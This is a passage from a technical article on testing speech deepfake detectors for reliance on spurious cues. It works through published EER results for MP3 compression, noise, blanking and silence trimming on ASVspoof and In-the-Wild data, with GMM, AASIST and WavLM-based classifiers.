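Here m_te,i is 1 under test-only treatment (0011), m_tr,i is 1 under train-only treatment (1100), and each is 0 otherwise. The distance between the classes becomes d + γ_te under test-only treatment and d + γ_tr under train-only treatment. For the GMM detector with noisy test data, γ_te would be about −2.9σ. The two coefficients must be separate because treating only the test data can do much more damage than treating only the training data, or the reverse. A third such term, for 1111, would allow for an effect that remains when both are treated, which the original equation also sets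 to zero.

To keep the common shifts, the experimenter should standardise each model's scores on both test versions with the mean and standard deviation of that model's development scores. This puts different models on a similar scale without hiding the treatment's effect on the test scores. The equation still assumes equal shifts for the two one-sided codes and equal variances in all conditions. For a single treatment, a table of each class's mean and standard deviation in all four cells avoids both assumptions and shows just as clearly which class's scores shifted.

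### What to report

Müller and colleagues found that RawNet2's EER rose from 3.61% with silence to 15.50% without it. They describe removing silence during training, but do not state whether they also trimmed the test recordings for this experiment. The rise of 11.9 points could therefore be either the effect of trimming only the training data or the loss that remains when both sets are trimmed.

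A report of a one-sided experiment should state:

- which of the training, development and test sets received the treatment, at what strength and with what exceptions;
- which data the experimenter used to choose checkpoints, layers and settings;
- the number of seeds, the variation between them and any failed runs;
- for every cell, the EER and the rates of misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold, with the source of that threshold;
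- an interval for each difference between cells, with the unit of resampling (files, speakers or seeds), the number of resamples, the number of comparisons and any adjustment for it.

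## Worked case: five treatments on two speech detectors

Sahidullah and colleagues tested the GMM detector and AASIST on the train and test combinations for five treatments of the ASVspoof 2019 data. Shim and colleagues had introduced the treatments and their settings in 2023.

| Treatment | Effect on a recording | Setting, drawn at random for each recording |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | An encoder compresses it and a decoder turns it back into a waveform | Bit rate from 16 to 256 kilobits per second (kbps) |
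| White noise | It gains noise with equal power at all frequencies | Signal-to-noise ratio from 0 to 30 decibels |
| Loudness normalisation | A constant gain brings it to a target loudness | Target from −31 to −13 decibels relative to digital full scale |
| Blanking of non-speech | Some of its quiet 25-millisecond frames become exact zeros | Share of the non-speech frames (range not published) |
| µ-law coding | Each sample moves to the nearest of 255 levels | None |

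The experimenters saved the treated recordings in the same 16-bit format as the originals, so the file format was not a cue. Blanking, unlike trimming, keeps the length of every pause. It also leaves some of the original background sound, because it affects only a random share of the non-speech frames.

### The Gaussian mixture model

The table gives the EER in each cell for the GMM detector. The last three columns follow from the published figures.

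| Treatment | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 7.92% | 44.83% | 22.49% | 12.23% | 32.6 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Noise | 7.92% | 52.55% | 43.51% | 23.59% | 29.0 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Blanking | 7.92% | 65.10% | 11.62% | 31.79% | 33.3 | 23.9 | 58% |
| Loudness | 7.92% | 8.70% | 7.73% | 8.22% | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| µ-law | 7.92% | 8.30% | 11.62% | 8.69% | −0.4 | 0.8 | – |

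For loudness and µ-law coding, the test-only loss is less than a point, too small to divide meaningfully into shares.

The original GMM did little better than guessing on compressed test recordings, mostly because it had not been trained on compressed speech. A GMM trained on compressed speech had an EER of 12.23% on compressed speech, so the recordings still contained most of the evidence this type of detector can use.

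Noise was harmful whether it was added to only the training data or only the test data. The GMM trained on noisy speech had an EER of 43.51% on the original recordings, even though its training data included speech with fairly faint noise. One possible reason is that noise 30 decibels below the speech can still fill pauses and drown out the quietest frequency bands. Clean recordings would then look quite different from anything in the noisy training set. After the GMM was retrained on noisy data, 15.7 points of the loss on noisy test data remained, so noise also hid evidence that the GMM needed.

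Blanking is the most lopsided case. The EER was 65.10% when only the test data were blanked and 11.62% when only the training data were. That would fit a model that relied too much on the sound of the pauses, but the published table also gives 11.62% as the train-only EER for µ-law coding. The match could be a coincidence, because with 7,355 genuine recordings the EER can change in steps of about 0.014 points. It could also be a copying error, in which case the train-only result for one of the two treatments is unknown. Such an error would not change the recovered and lasting parts, which don't use this cell.

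The lasting part for blanking doesn't measure how much the GMM depends on silence. The retrained model could still use the length of the pauses and any remaining background sound. On the other hand, the blanked frames may have caused errors, because exact zeros produce extreme values in a detector that uses the log spectrum.

### Why blanking reversed the ranking

An EER of 65.10% means genuine recordings tended to score lower than fakes. Treating one test class at a time shows how this happened.

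| Treatment of the test data | Fakes only | Genuine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 4.01% | 61.26% | 44.83% |
| Noise | 21.06% | 32.28% | 52.55% |
| Blanking | 1.82% | 87.18% | 65.10% |
| Loudness | 8.28% | 8.32% | 8.70% |
| µ-law | 4.72% | 12.92% | 8.30% |

Blanking only the fakes reduced the EER from 7.92% to 1.82%, so it made them look more fake. Blanking only the genuine recordings raised the EER to 87.18%, so it made them look fake too, and the effect was much larger.

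A rough calculation shows that these two shifts account for the combined result. With normal curves of equal width, as before, the EER is Φ(−D/2), where D is the distance between the class means in standard deviations.

- **No treatment:** an EER of 7.92% corresponds to D = 2.8.
- **Blanked fakes:** 1.82% corresponds to D = 4.2, so the mean score of the fakes fell by 1.4.
- **Blanked genuine speech:** 87.18% corresponds to D = −2.3, so the mean score of genuine speech fell by 5.1.
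- **Both blanked:** D = 2.8 + 1.4 − 5.1 = −0.9, which gives an EER of about 67%, close to the measured 65.10%.

Genuine speech probably moved further because it contains more silence to blank. When Sahidullah and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the proportion of non-speech in each recording, its EER was 20.45%.

µ-law coding lowered the mean scores of fakes and genuine speech by about half a standard deviation each, so the distance between them hardly changed. This small effect is misleading, because an operator who kept the old threshold would reject more genuine speech. Under the same assumptions, misses would rise from about 8% to 20%, while false alarms would fall from 8% to about 3%.

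Noise affected the GMM differently. The EER rose whichever class was noisy, so the noise did more than make everything look fake. It may have raised the scores of some fakes, or spread out the scores of both classes because its strength varied.

These one-class EERs don't add up to the EER for both classes, because each EER has its own threshold. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own version of the test in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. They applied it to AASIST with neural audio codecs, which use neural networks to compress sound. Compressing both classes with the codec DAC, at only 0.5 kbps, gave an EER of 63.47%, and most of the damage was to genuine speech. Inside the detector, the compressed genuine recordings had moved close to the fakes, while the compressed fakes had hardly moved. X-Codec did more damage by making fakes harder to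 recognise.

The two classes' contributions do add up if the experimenter keeps one threshold and uses a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. Rubio and colleagues measured such a cost for detectors built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech network. For a detector trained on the 2019 data, strong noise added 5.20 times the original cost when only the fakes were noisy and 5.07 times when both classes were, so nearly all the extra errors were fakes that passed. For a similar detector trained on the ASVspoof 5 data as well, the figures were 1.43 and 49.66, so most of the increase came from genuine speech that was rejected. The multiples look large because the original costs were only 0.004 and 0.006. Even with the same noise and type of detector, which class accounts for most of the extra errors can depend on the training data.

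### AASIST with data augmentation

The AASIST detector in the 2026 experiments used a form of data augmentation called RawBoost. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021) designed it to imitate the distortions of telephone speech, using random filtering, short bursts of noise and steady background noise. The "original" training data therefore already contained some noise.

Sahidullah and colleagues' table of error rates has no untreated baseline for this detector. The baseline appears in one corner of their heatmaps, and *Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) reports an error rate of 1.59% for AASIST-L with RawBoost. AASIST-L is a small version of the network, with 85,000 parameters. Its one-class results in that paper for MP3, noise and loudness match those in the 2026 table to two decimal places. The 2026 results almost certainly come from the same model, so 1.59% is the right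 baseline.

| Treatment | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Test fakes only | Genuine test speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 1.59% | 3.71% | 2.31% | 3.12% | 1.62% | 3.96% |
| Noise | 1.59% | 14.71% | 3.50% | 4.05% | 1.06% | 13.27% |
| Blanking | 1.59% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.62% | 1.56% | 1.82% |
| Loudness | 1.59% | 2.31% | 2.31% | 2.98% | 1.52% | 2.38% |
| µ-law | 1.59% | 1.78% | 1.84% | 1.88% | 1.62% | 1.60% |

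The published table gives a single EER for each cell, with no range over seeds or speakers. Most differences in these rows are less than a point and could be due to chance.

The loss under noise is too large for that. Retraining recovered 10.7 of the 13.1 points, or 81%, and most of the damage was to genuine speech. Treating only the training data raised the EER by 1.9 points. This asymmetry could come from either excess reliance on a cue that noise destroys or the varied strength of the noise in training.

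The GMM was trained on the same range of noise levels and still failed on clean speech, so a wide range is not enough for every detector, although it may be enough for AASIST. An experiment with a single noise level would help to settle this, but neither team ran one.

RawBoost also makes the asymmetry smaller. In *Beyond Silence*, adding noise to only the genuine test recordings gave AASIST-L an EER of 35.50% without RawBoost and 13.27% with it. For MP3, the EERs were 8.78% and 3.96%.

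The mild result for MP3 also depends on the choice of bit rates. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested the standard AASIST, without RawBoost, at fixed bit rates. They compressed each test recording with MP3 or a similar format (AAC or Opus), chosen at random.

| Bit rate | EER of AASIST |
|---|---|
| No compression | 0.83% |
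| 96 kbps | 0.91% |
| 48 kbps | 1.01% |
| 24 kbps | 2.30% |
| 12 kbps | 13.13% |

Almost all the damage was at the lowest bit rates. If bit rates are spread evenly between 16 and 256 kbps, only about 13% of recordings fall below 48 kbps, so an average over the whole range can look good even if the detector performs badly on heavily compressed calls.

Blanking had no visible effect on AASIST, but the detector may still use the length of the pauses, which blanking preserves. In *Beyond Silence*, removing the silences from the test recordings raised the same model's EER from 1.59% to 27.79%.

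### Tolerating a treatment and learning it as a cue

The test-only cell measures how well a trained detector tolerates a treatment. It does not show whether the same kind of detector would learn to use the treatment as a cue if the training data linked it to one class. Sahidullah and colleagues tested this separately with the class-dependent treatments, in which the planted cue either stays with its class in the test data or switches to the other class.

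In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for training with treated genuine speech, and the second is for training with treated fakes. The results without RawBoost are from 2023.

| Treatment | GMM, cue kept | GMM, cue switched | AASIST with RawBoost, kept | AASIST with RawBoost, switched | AASIST without RawBoost, kept | AASIST without RawBoost, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
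| MP3 | 0.00 / 0.00% | 99.99 / 97.85% | 0.88 / 0.52% | 35.96 / 36.03% | 0.01 / 0.01% | 94.00 / 99.93% |
| Noise | 0.00 / 0.01% | 99.98 / 99.99% | 0.22 / 0.01% | 99.82 / 99.95% | 0.00 / 0.00% | 99.98 / 99.98% |
| Blanking | 2.40 / 0.57% | 81.67 / 90.53% | 1.33 / 0.56% | 1.90 / 27.06% | 1.06 / 0.38% | 3.52 / 35.67% |
| Loudness | 7.61 / 7.83% | 8.44 / 9.00% | 2.20 / 1.32% | 7.79 / 9.88% | 1.60 / 0.66% | 20.66 / 23.86% |
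| µ-law | 0.41 / 0.38% | 78.79 / 82.02% | 1.98 / 1.62% | 2.26 / 1.64% | 0.80 / 0.25% | 48.54 / 41.98% |

µ-law coding shows the contrast most clearly. As a plain change to the test data, it raised the GMM's EER only from 7.92% to 8.30%. When it was linked to a class in training, the EER fell to about 0.4% if the link remained in the test and rose to about 80% if it was reversed. The coding leaves a faint trace. A GMM trained on ordinary recordings has no reason to use that trace, but it becomes very useful when it identifies the class of every training example.

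AASIST with RawBoost shows a similar contrast for MP3. Its EER was 3.71% when all the test recordings were compressed, but about 36% when a planted link between compression and class was reversed. A good test-only result therefore doesn't mean it is safe to collect the two classes in different audio formats.

In the results without RawBoost, the 2023 paper lists the same error rates for AASIST-L and another network, LCNN, in every row. The regression coefficients for the two networks differ, so the networks can't have produced the same scores, and one column must be wrong. *Beyond Silence* gives an untreated EER of 1.39% for AASIST-L without RawBoost, which matches the baseline in the duplicated columns. This suggests that the figures belong to AASIST-L and that the LCNN column is the misprint.

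If that's right, RawBoost made the network much less likely to use some planted cues. The EER with a switched MP3 cue fell from at least 94% to 36%, and with a switched µ-law cue from more than 40% to about 2%. But it didn't help with the planted white noise, where the EER stayed close to 100%. RawBoost adds noise to both classes, so a model can't use that noise to tell them apart, but the planted noise still occurred in only one class, and the network evidently learned to recognise it.

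Loudness normalisation gave the smallest effects for the GMM, but this may reflect the treatment more than the detector. A constant gain changes only the volume, and the random target volumes may overlap with those of ordinary recordings, so the treatment added only a weak cue. An experimenter could test whether a detector would learn to use volume by making one class consistently louder than the other.

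Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that treating fakes in training affects neural detectors more than treating genuine speech does. For AASIST with RawBoost, most of the support for this comes from blanking. The EER was 27.06% when fakes were blanked in training and genuine speech in the test, but 1.90% when the classes were switched. The gap may arise because fakes contain less silence to blank, so the cue was weak in the blanked test fakes and strong in the blanked genuine test recordings.

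*Beyond Silence* also reports experiments that treated only one class in training and left the test data alone. For AASIST-L with RawBoost, adding noise only to the genuine training recordings gave an EER of 71.02%, and adding it only to the training fakes gave 15.48%. Adding noise to both classes in training gave 3.50%. The test recordings were the same each time, so most of the damage in the one-class experiments came from the link between noise and the label rather than from the noise itself.

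The EER of 71.02% also fits the difference in noise level between the original classes. A model that has learned to associate noise with genuine speech would rank the classes the wrong way round if the fakes seemed slightly noisier than the genuine recordings. That would also explain why linking noise to fake speech did less harm.

Some training sets contain links of this kind for practical reasons. Many recent speech generators use a neural codec to produce their final waveform, but many are proprietary, so detector developers sometimes pass genuine speech through a codec and label the result as fake. Abdullah and colleagues tested detectors trained this way on genuine and fake speech that had both been compressed with neural codecs. The EER of one large detector rose from 1.01% to an average of 51.2% on the FoR dataset. Detectors trained without such data generally degraded less, but they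 also differed in design, so the comparison isn't as well controlled as the planted-cue experiments.

### Partly treated test sets

Real recordings are rarely all treated or all untreated. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore varied the treated share of each test class and plotted the EERs as heatmaps, with the treated share of the fakes on one axis and that of the genuine recordings on the other. At the corners, each class is either completely treated or not treated at all.

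For models trained on original data, the EER rose gradually as more of the genuine recordings received MP3 compression, noise or blanking. The effect was clearest for the GMM. The share of treated fakes mattered less. For models trained with one treated class, most heatmaps showed a diagonal pattern, with a low EER in the corner where the planted cue stayed on its class and a high EER in the opposite corner, where the cue had switched classes. AASIST with RawBoost had the mildest patterns overall, but noise still affected it strongly.

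Filling in a heatmap does not require any new scores, because a partly treated test set is a mixture of scores the experimenter already has. If a share ρ of the genuine recordings is treated, the miss rate at any threshold is

(1 − ρ) × (miss rate on original recordings) + ρ × (miss rate on treated recordings).

The false alarm rate of the fakes follows the same rule, and the EER is where the two rates meet.

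With the normal curves from the blanking calculation, leaving the fakes untreated, the GMM's EER would rise as follows.

| Share of genuine recordings blanked | Approximate EER |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 87% |

At a share of 10%, the EER of 14% combines two very different rejection rates. At the corresponding threshold, the detector would reject nearly every blanked genuine recording but only about 4% of the other genuine recordings. If blanking came from a particular phone network that replaces quiet passages with zeros, the detector would reject almost all of that network's genuine callers.

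## Worked case: silence in a benchmark for fake speech

Removing silence is a more targeted test than general changes to audio such as noise or compression, because researchers already knew that genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data have longer silences at either end than the fakes do. Several teams have tested some of the four combinations of training and test data with and without these silences, and two have tested all four.

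### Classifying recordings by silence alone

Müller and colleagues first measured how well silence predicts the label. They gave a small neural network only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording. The network's EER was 15.12% on the evaluation part of the data and 31.09% on the development part. It also worked on the 2021 edition of the competition, with EERs of 19.93% on telephone speech and 17.42% on speech compressed with media codecs. Adding the duration of silence as an input to larger networks that already received the whole recording did not reduce their error. The researchers presume that these networks could already measure silence from the recording.

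The gap between the two parts of the 2019 data comes from the mix of attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, used a voice activity detector to mark each 10-millisecond frame as speech or silence. They then scored each recording by its share of silent frames, without training anything.

| Part | Attacks | EER from the share of silence |
|---|---|---|
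| Development | A01, A03, A04 | 2.0–12.9% |
| Development | A02, A05, A06 | 46.6–50.4% |
| Evaluation | A07–A16 | 0.2–7.9% |
| Evaluation | A17–A19 | 46.1–47.3% |

For ten of the thirteen evaluation attacks, the share of silence is almost enough to identify the fakes. The other three attacks convert an existing human recording and keep its pauses. In the development part, detection is close to chance for half of the attacks, which raises the EER for the whole part to 31.7%, compared with 18.2% for the evaluation part.

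The training part has the same six attacks as the development part, so silence is a more reliable cue for the new attacks than for the ones a detector trains on. The organisers included new algorithms to make the evaluation harder, but these algorithms made it easier for a detector that relied on silence.

A detector can use more than the duration of silence. Zhang and colleagues also masked all the speech in the recordings, so that SENet, a network that takes spectrograms as input, had only the position, length and sound of the silences. Its EER was 6.24%, compared with 1.14% on complete recordings. It even detected A18, one of the three attacks that keep human pauses, with an EER of 6.22%. These experiments show how much a detector could gain from silence, but not whether one trained on complete recordings uses it.

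### Known and unseen attacks after retraining

Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes a recording as a sequence of short slices, on the original data. When they trimmed the silence from the ends of the test recordings only, the LSTM's EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. In a separate experiment, they trimmed both the training and the test recordings, and the EER was 27.28%. Retraining on trimmed recordings therefore removed about 8 of the 28 points that trimming the test recordings had added, or about 29%. This share is approximate because the LSTM's EER without any trimming was slightly different in the second experiment, at 8.33%.

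They also trained two other networks with and without trimming, running each configuration twice.

| Network | Development, original | Development, trimmed | Evaluation, original | Evaluation, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.08% | 8.83% | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 0.15% | 0.68% | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 0.84% | 6.21% | 8.33% | 27.28% |

The retrained networks remained fairly accurate on the development recordings, which come from new speakers but known attacks. The CNN, for instance, misclassified fewer than 1% of trimmed development recordings but more than a quarter of trimmed evaluation recordings. The trimmed speech evidently still contained traces of the six training algorithms, but what the networks learned from those traces didn't carry over to most of the new algorithms.

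A second treatment gave similar results. Instead of trimming, Müller and colleagues gave the networks a random 2.4-second slice of each recording, which only sometimes includes the opening or closing silence. The evaluation EERs were between 19% and 25%. Shorter input can't be the main reason for these high EERs, because the same networks had EERs between 0.6% and 4.5% on the development part.

The contrast between known and unseen attacks could also arise because silence is a weaker cue in the development part, so removing it should do less damage there. The attacks A16 and A19 help to separate the two explanations, because they reuse training algorithms but belong to the evaluation part. Zhang and colleagues tested AASIST after removing all silence, including pauses between words. For A16, where silence is a strong cue, the EER rose from 0.95% to 12.4% when they treated only the test data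 and fell to 4.78% after retraining. For A07 and A12, two unseen attacks, it was still 38.0% and 35.8% after retraining. SENet behaved similarly. A third network, LCNN, still had an EER of 30.3% for A16 after retraining, but it also had trouble with known attacks in the development part. For AASIST and SENet at least, familiarity with the algorithm seems to matter more than the strength of the silence cue.

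### Three and four cells

The next table covers the three detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested and two versions of AASIST-L, for which Shim and colleagues measured all four cells in *Beyond Silence*. All figures are for the evaluation part, and the last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Detector | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part | Share of loss recovered |
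|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.14% | 25.5% | – | 20.1% | 5.4 | 19.0 | 22% |
| LCNN | 6.76% | 28.7% | – | 26.4% | 2.3 | 19.6 | 10% |
| AASIST | 1.59% | 23.8% | – | 21.0% | 2.8 | 19.4 | 13% |
| AASIST-L | 1.39% | 25.14% | 35.05% | 18.65% | 6.5 | 17.3 | 27% |
| AASIST-L with RawBoost | 1.59% | 27.79% | 45.52% | 19.73% | 8.1 | 18.1 | 31% |

Without E(T,O), the first three rows look like the example of a removed cue. Their error stays near 20% or above after retraining, so these detectors had no adequate substitute for silence on the evaluation attacks. If unfamiliar input or excess reliance had been the only problem, the recovered part would have been much larger.

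RawBoost did not help, probably because its filtering and added noise don't change how long the silences are.

Removing the silence cue doesn't by itself explain the train-only results in the last two rows. The retrained AASIST-L had an EER of 35.05% on original recordings and 18.65% on treated ones. If it had only learned to do without silence, it should have done about as well on both. With RawBoost, the EER on the originals was 45.52%, which is close to guessing.

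The way Shim and colleagues removed silence may explain this. They cut every silence longer than 50 milliseconds throughout each recording and joined the remaining pieces. Such speech contains no ordinary pauses, so normal recordings are unfamiliar to a network trained on it. Genuine recordings have the most silence, so if the network gives lower scores to recordings with pauses, the scores of genuine recordings will move closer to those of fakes. The results therefore combine two of the earlier patterns, a lost cue and unfamiliar input, and the interaction is very large, at −40 points without RawBoost.

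Larger detectors also perform worse when test recordings lack silence. Elabid and Arar describe a 2024 study in which Wang, Yu and colleagues measured the same three cells as Zhang's team for ten detectors, including fine-tuned versions of the pretrained speech network wav2vec 2.0. Changes to non-speech affected Rubio and colleagues' pretrained detector more than the other changes they made to test recordings.

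### A frozen speech network

Elabid and Arar used WavLM Base, a pretrained network with about 94 million parameters, and kept it fixed. It had been trained on 960 hours of audiobook speech without any labels for real or fake. For every 20 milliseconds of sound, each of its 12 layers produces a list of 768 numbers. They summarised these numbers over the whole recording by their means, with or without their standard deviations. They then trained a small two-layer classifier to separate genuine speech from fakes using the summary of one WavLM layer.

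WavLM stays frozen, so training cannot change how sensitive its features are to silence. Only the small classifier can learn to use silence as a cue. Elabid and Arar trimmed only the ends of the recordings, at 40 dB, and left the pauses between words in place.

The table gives the results for five layers, with both means and standard deviations. Some cells follow from the published differences between cells.

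| Layer | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15% | 20.73% | 12.05% | 15.97% | 4.8 | 12.8 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.48% | 7.75% | 5.37% | 5.99% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 28% |
| 5 | 1.37% | 8.27% | 4.86% | 5.03% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 47% |
| 7 | 3.23% | 11.83% | 6.33% | 6.72% | 5.1 | 3.5 | 59% |
| 12 | 5.89% | 20.56% | 11.74% | 11.94% | 8.6 | 6.1 | 59% |

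At layer 4, trimming only the test recordings adds 6.27 points to the error. Retraining removes 1.76 of those points, or 28%, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 2.56 points.

The retrained classifier does about equally well on original and trimmed recordings, with EERs of 5.37% and 5.99%. Ordinary silence therefore does not seem to disturb a classifier trained without it, which is evidence against the explanation that applied to AASIST-L. Both EERs are well above 1.48%, as expected if trimming removed a useful cue that the remaining features could not replace. The small part of the loss that retraining recovered may come from the unfamiliar abrupt starts of trimmed recordings, or from a classifier that relied on silence more than it needed to.

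The same contrast appears at every layer and with either kind of summary. Trimming the test recordings adds 6.3 to 19.9 points for classifiers trained on original audio, but 0.1 to 4.1 points for those trained on trimmed audio, and in half of the 24 configurations the interval includes zero. Training on trimmed audio also makes classifiers 2.0 to 8.9 points worse on original recordings, because they no longer benefit from the silence.

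Retraining recovers a little over a quarter of the loss at layers 1 to 4, and roughly 60% from layer 6 onwards. The deeper layers are therefore closer to the example of excess reliance. Their features contained other usable evidence that a classifier trained on original audio did not fully use.

The layers differ in how much evidence remains when silence is removed. Layer 1 has little, so most of its loss is permanent. A difference in how well the layers represent silence is unlikely to be the reason. Elabid and Arar trained simple linear models to predict the duration of the opening silence from each layer, and these explained about 74% of its variation at every layer.

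The lasting loss at layer 4 is much smaller than the losses of 17 to 20 points for the detectors in the previous table, partly because those experiments also removed pauses within the speech. When Zhang and colleagues used a coarser voice activity detector, which leaves more silence, SENet's EER after retraining fell from 20.1% to 8.7%. But the networks that Müller and colleagues retrained still had EERs of 26% to 27%, even with the same trimming program and 40 dB threshold that Elabid and Arar used. Those networks learned only from the ASVspoof training recordings. WavLM's much broader training probably gave the classifier features that work better on unseen attacks, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

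Even for WavLM, the true loss could be larger, because trimming at 40 dB left some of the silence cue in place. With stricter thresholds, which may also remove quiet speech, the lasting part at layer 4 was 6.6 points at 20 dB and 6.8 points at 15 dB.

### Differences between attacks

Results vary widely across the thirteen attacks, which an average doesn't show. The figures below are for Zhang and colleagues' AASIST detector, with the EER obtained from the share of silence alone for comparison.

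| Attack | Share of silence alone | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | 2.60% | 0.04% | 0.67% | 0.10% |
| A10 | 0.39% | 1.24% | 51.3% | 45.6% |
| A11 | 0.42% | 0.45% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| A13 | 0.20% | 0.14% | 13.9% | 6.58% |
| A17 | 47.3% | 1.69% | 5.49% | 1.87% |

A10 and A11 both use Tacotron 2, a neural network that turns text into a spectrogram, which a second program converts into sound. Zhang and colleagues explain that its output has no silence at the beginning or end, so a detector can easily recognise it. The speech itself is high quality and has few other signs that it is fake.

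Both errors for A10 are close to chance, but for different reasons. With the threshold at zero, the original detector rejected more genuine recordings once their silence was removed, as if missing silence were a sign of a fake. The retrained detector accepted more of the A10 fakes. Retraining had stopped it from treating missing silence as a sign of a fake, but gave it no other way to recognise this attack.

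Elabid and Arar also found that the EER rose most for A10. When they trimmed both the training and test recordings, it rose by 16.7 to 24.3 points across the configurations of layers 3 to 5, from at most 4.5% to between 20% and 29%. A11 and A15 came next, with increases of 4 to 14 points.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of detector, which combines several small models that each look for one kind of flaw in synthetic speech. To check for this shortcut, its developers added a model that used only the durations of silences. That model provided very strong evidence that A10's speech was fake, whereas the other models had been weak on A10.

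A strong silence cue does not by itself make a detector vulnerable. Silence identifies A13 more reliably than it does A10, yet trimming raised the EER for A13 by only 0.04 to 0.12 points in Elabid and Arar's experiments. A13 produces its sound by spectral filtering, as one of the training attacks does, so the classifiers may have detected traces of that method. Detectors also performed well on A09, whose fakes have little silence but whose waveform generator is similar to others in the training data.

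Trimming silence at 40 dB improved Elabid and Arar's classifiers on only one attack, A17, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. A17 converts human recordings and keeps their silences, so a classifier that associates silence with genuine speech will tend to accept its fakes, even within the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger improvement with LCNN, whose EER for A17 fell from 21.9% to 7.83% when they removed silence from both the training and test data.

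### Recordings from outside the benchmark

ASVspoof 2021 is a poor test of whether a detector depends on silence, because silence predicts the label there too. Its organisers therefore included hidden test recordings with the non-speech parts removed, and the top-ranked detectors did worse on them.

In the In-the-Wild recordings of public figures, the difference runs the other way.

| Median silence at the start | Genuine | Fake |
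|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, evaluation | 0.77 s | 0.05 s |
| In-the-Wild | 0.00 s | 0.24 s |

Learning to associate silence with genuine speech doesn't help a classifier on In-the-Wild and may cause errors. For layer 4 with means and standard deviations, the four errors were E(O,O) = 18.26%, E(O,T) = 17.63%, E(T,O) = 16.93% and E(T,T) = 15.08%. Every kind of trimming lowered the error, but the intervals for new speakers are wide.

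| Trimmed recordings | Change in EER | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | −0.63 | −1.80 to 0.44 |
| Training only | −1.32 | −4.70 to 2.09 |
| Both | −3.18 | −6.53 to 0.29 |

All three intervals include zero, partly because In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class.

The evidence is clearer at layers 6, 8 and 9, where trimming only the training data lowered the EER on untouched In-the-Wild recordings by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the interval excluded zero with both kinds of summary. None of the three invented examples has an E(T,O) below E(O,O), because their artefact predicts the label equally well in the original training and test data. When the link between cue and label is absent or reversed in the test data, a model that never learned the cue can do better. Some caution is necessary because only these six of the 24 unadjusted intervals exclude zero, and both intervals at layer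 7 include it.

The improvement may also have a simpler cause, a closer match between the training and test data. Most genuine In-the-Wild recordings begin with speech, so trimming makes the training data more like them. This could lower the error even if the original classifier had made little use of silence.

The results for long recordings would fit this explanation. WavLM received only their central four seconds, which usually contain no silence from the ends. At layer 4, trimming only the training data reduced the EER on these recordings from 16.65% to 12.81%. For recordings of up to four seconds, which keep their silence, the same change reduced the EER only from 20.34% to 19.65%. Most of the improvement for these shorter recordings came from trimming the test data as well. In both groups, the classifier trained on trimmed audio did best when its test input had little silence at the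 ends.

The small effect of trimming only the test recordings is harder to explain. If the original classifiers associated silence with genuine speech, removing it from In-the-Wild fakes should have made those fakes easier to detect. One possible reason is that the fakes contained little silence to begin with. Their median of 0.24 seconds is much closer to that of the ASVspoof fakes than to that of the genuine recordings, so the classifiers may already have treated it as typical of a fake. Elabid and Arar also cite an analysis by Xiao, Lin and colleagues of two other pretrained networks. By their measure, the contrast between silence and speech accounted for 13–14% of the difference between genuine and fake recordings in ASVspoof, but at most 0.5% in In-the-Wild.

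### The ranking of the layers

Researchers often compare a network's layers to find out where it represents evidence that speech is synthetic. If a layer does well partly because it encodes information about silence that the classifier can use, trimming the silence may change how the layers rank.

Elabid and Arar compared the rankings from E(O,O) and E(T,T) using Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of layers keep their order:

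τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Twelve layers form 66 pairs. On the ASVspoof evaluation data, 52 pairs kept their order and 14 changed it, so τ = (52 − 14)/66 = 0.58. On In-the-Wild, τ was 0.73 with one kind of summary and 0.76 with the other.

At 40 dB, the best layer was still layer 5 on ASVspoof and layer 4 on In-the-Wild. Most of the disagreement on ASVspoof came from the first two layers. With means and standard deviations, layer 1 fell from sixth place to last and layer 2 from fifth to tenth, while layers 7 to 12 kept their relative order. At 15 dB, the best layer on ASVspoof changed from layer 5 to layer 6.

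A researcher who tested only the original recordings would therefore have chosen nearly the right layer but overestimated how much evidence of synthesis the earliest layers contain.

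## Deciding whether the lost cue was an artefact

If the error stays high after retraining, the treatment probably removed a useful cue. But the four cells would look the same whether that cue was an artefact or fair evidence, so the experimenter needs other checks to tell which it was. The easiest check uses only the dataset. A check that takes more work is to test the detector on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Finally, the experimenter has to argue how the cue got into the data, which requires knowing how people made the recordings.

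### Predicting the label from one property

A property-only classifier receives a single property of each recording, such as its noise level. Sahidullah and colleagues call it a nuisance classifier and hope that it will fail. They measure the property w in every training recording, fit a Gaussian mixture to its values in each class, and score a test recording by

ℓ = log [p(w | bona fide) / p(w | spoofed)].

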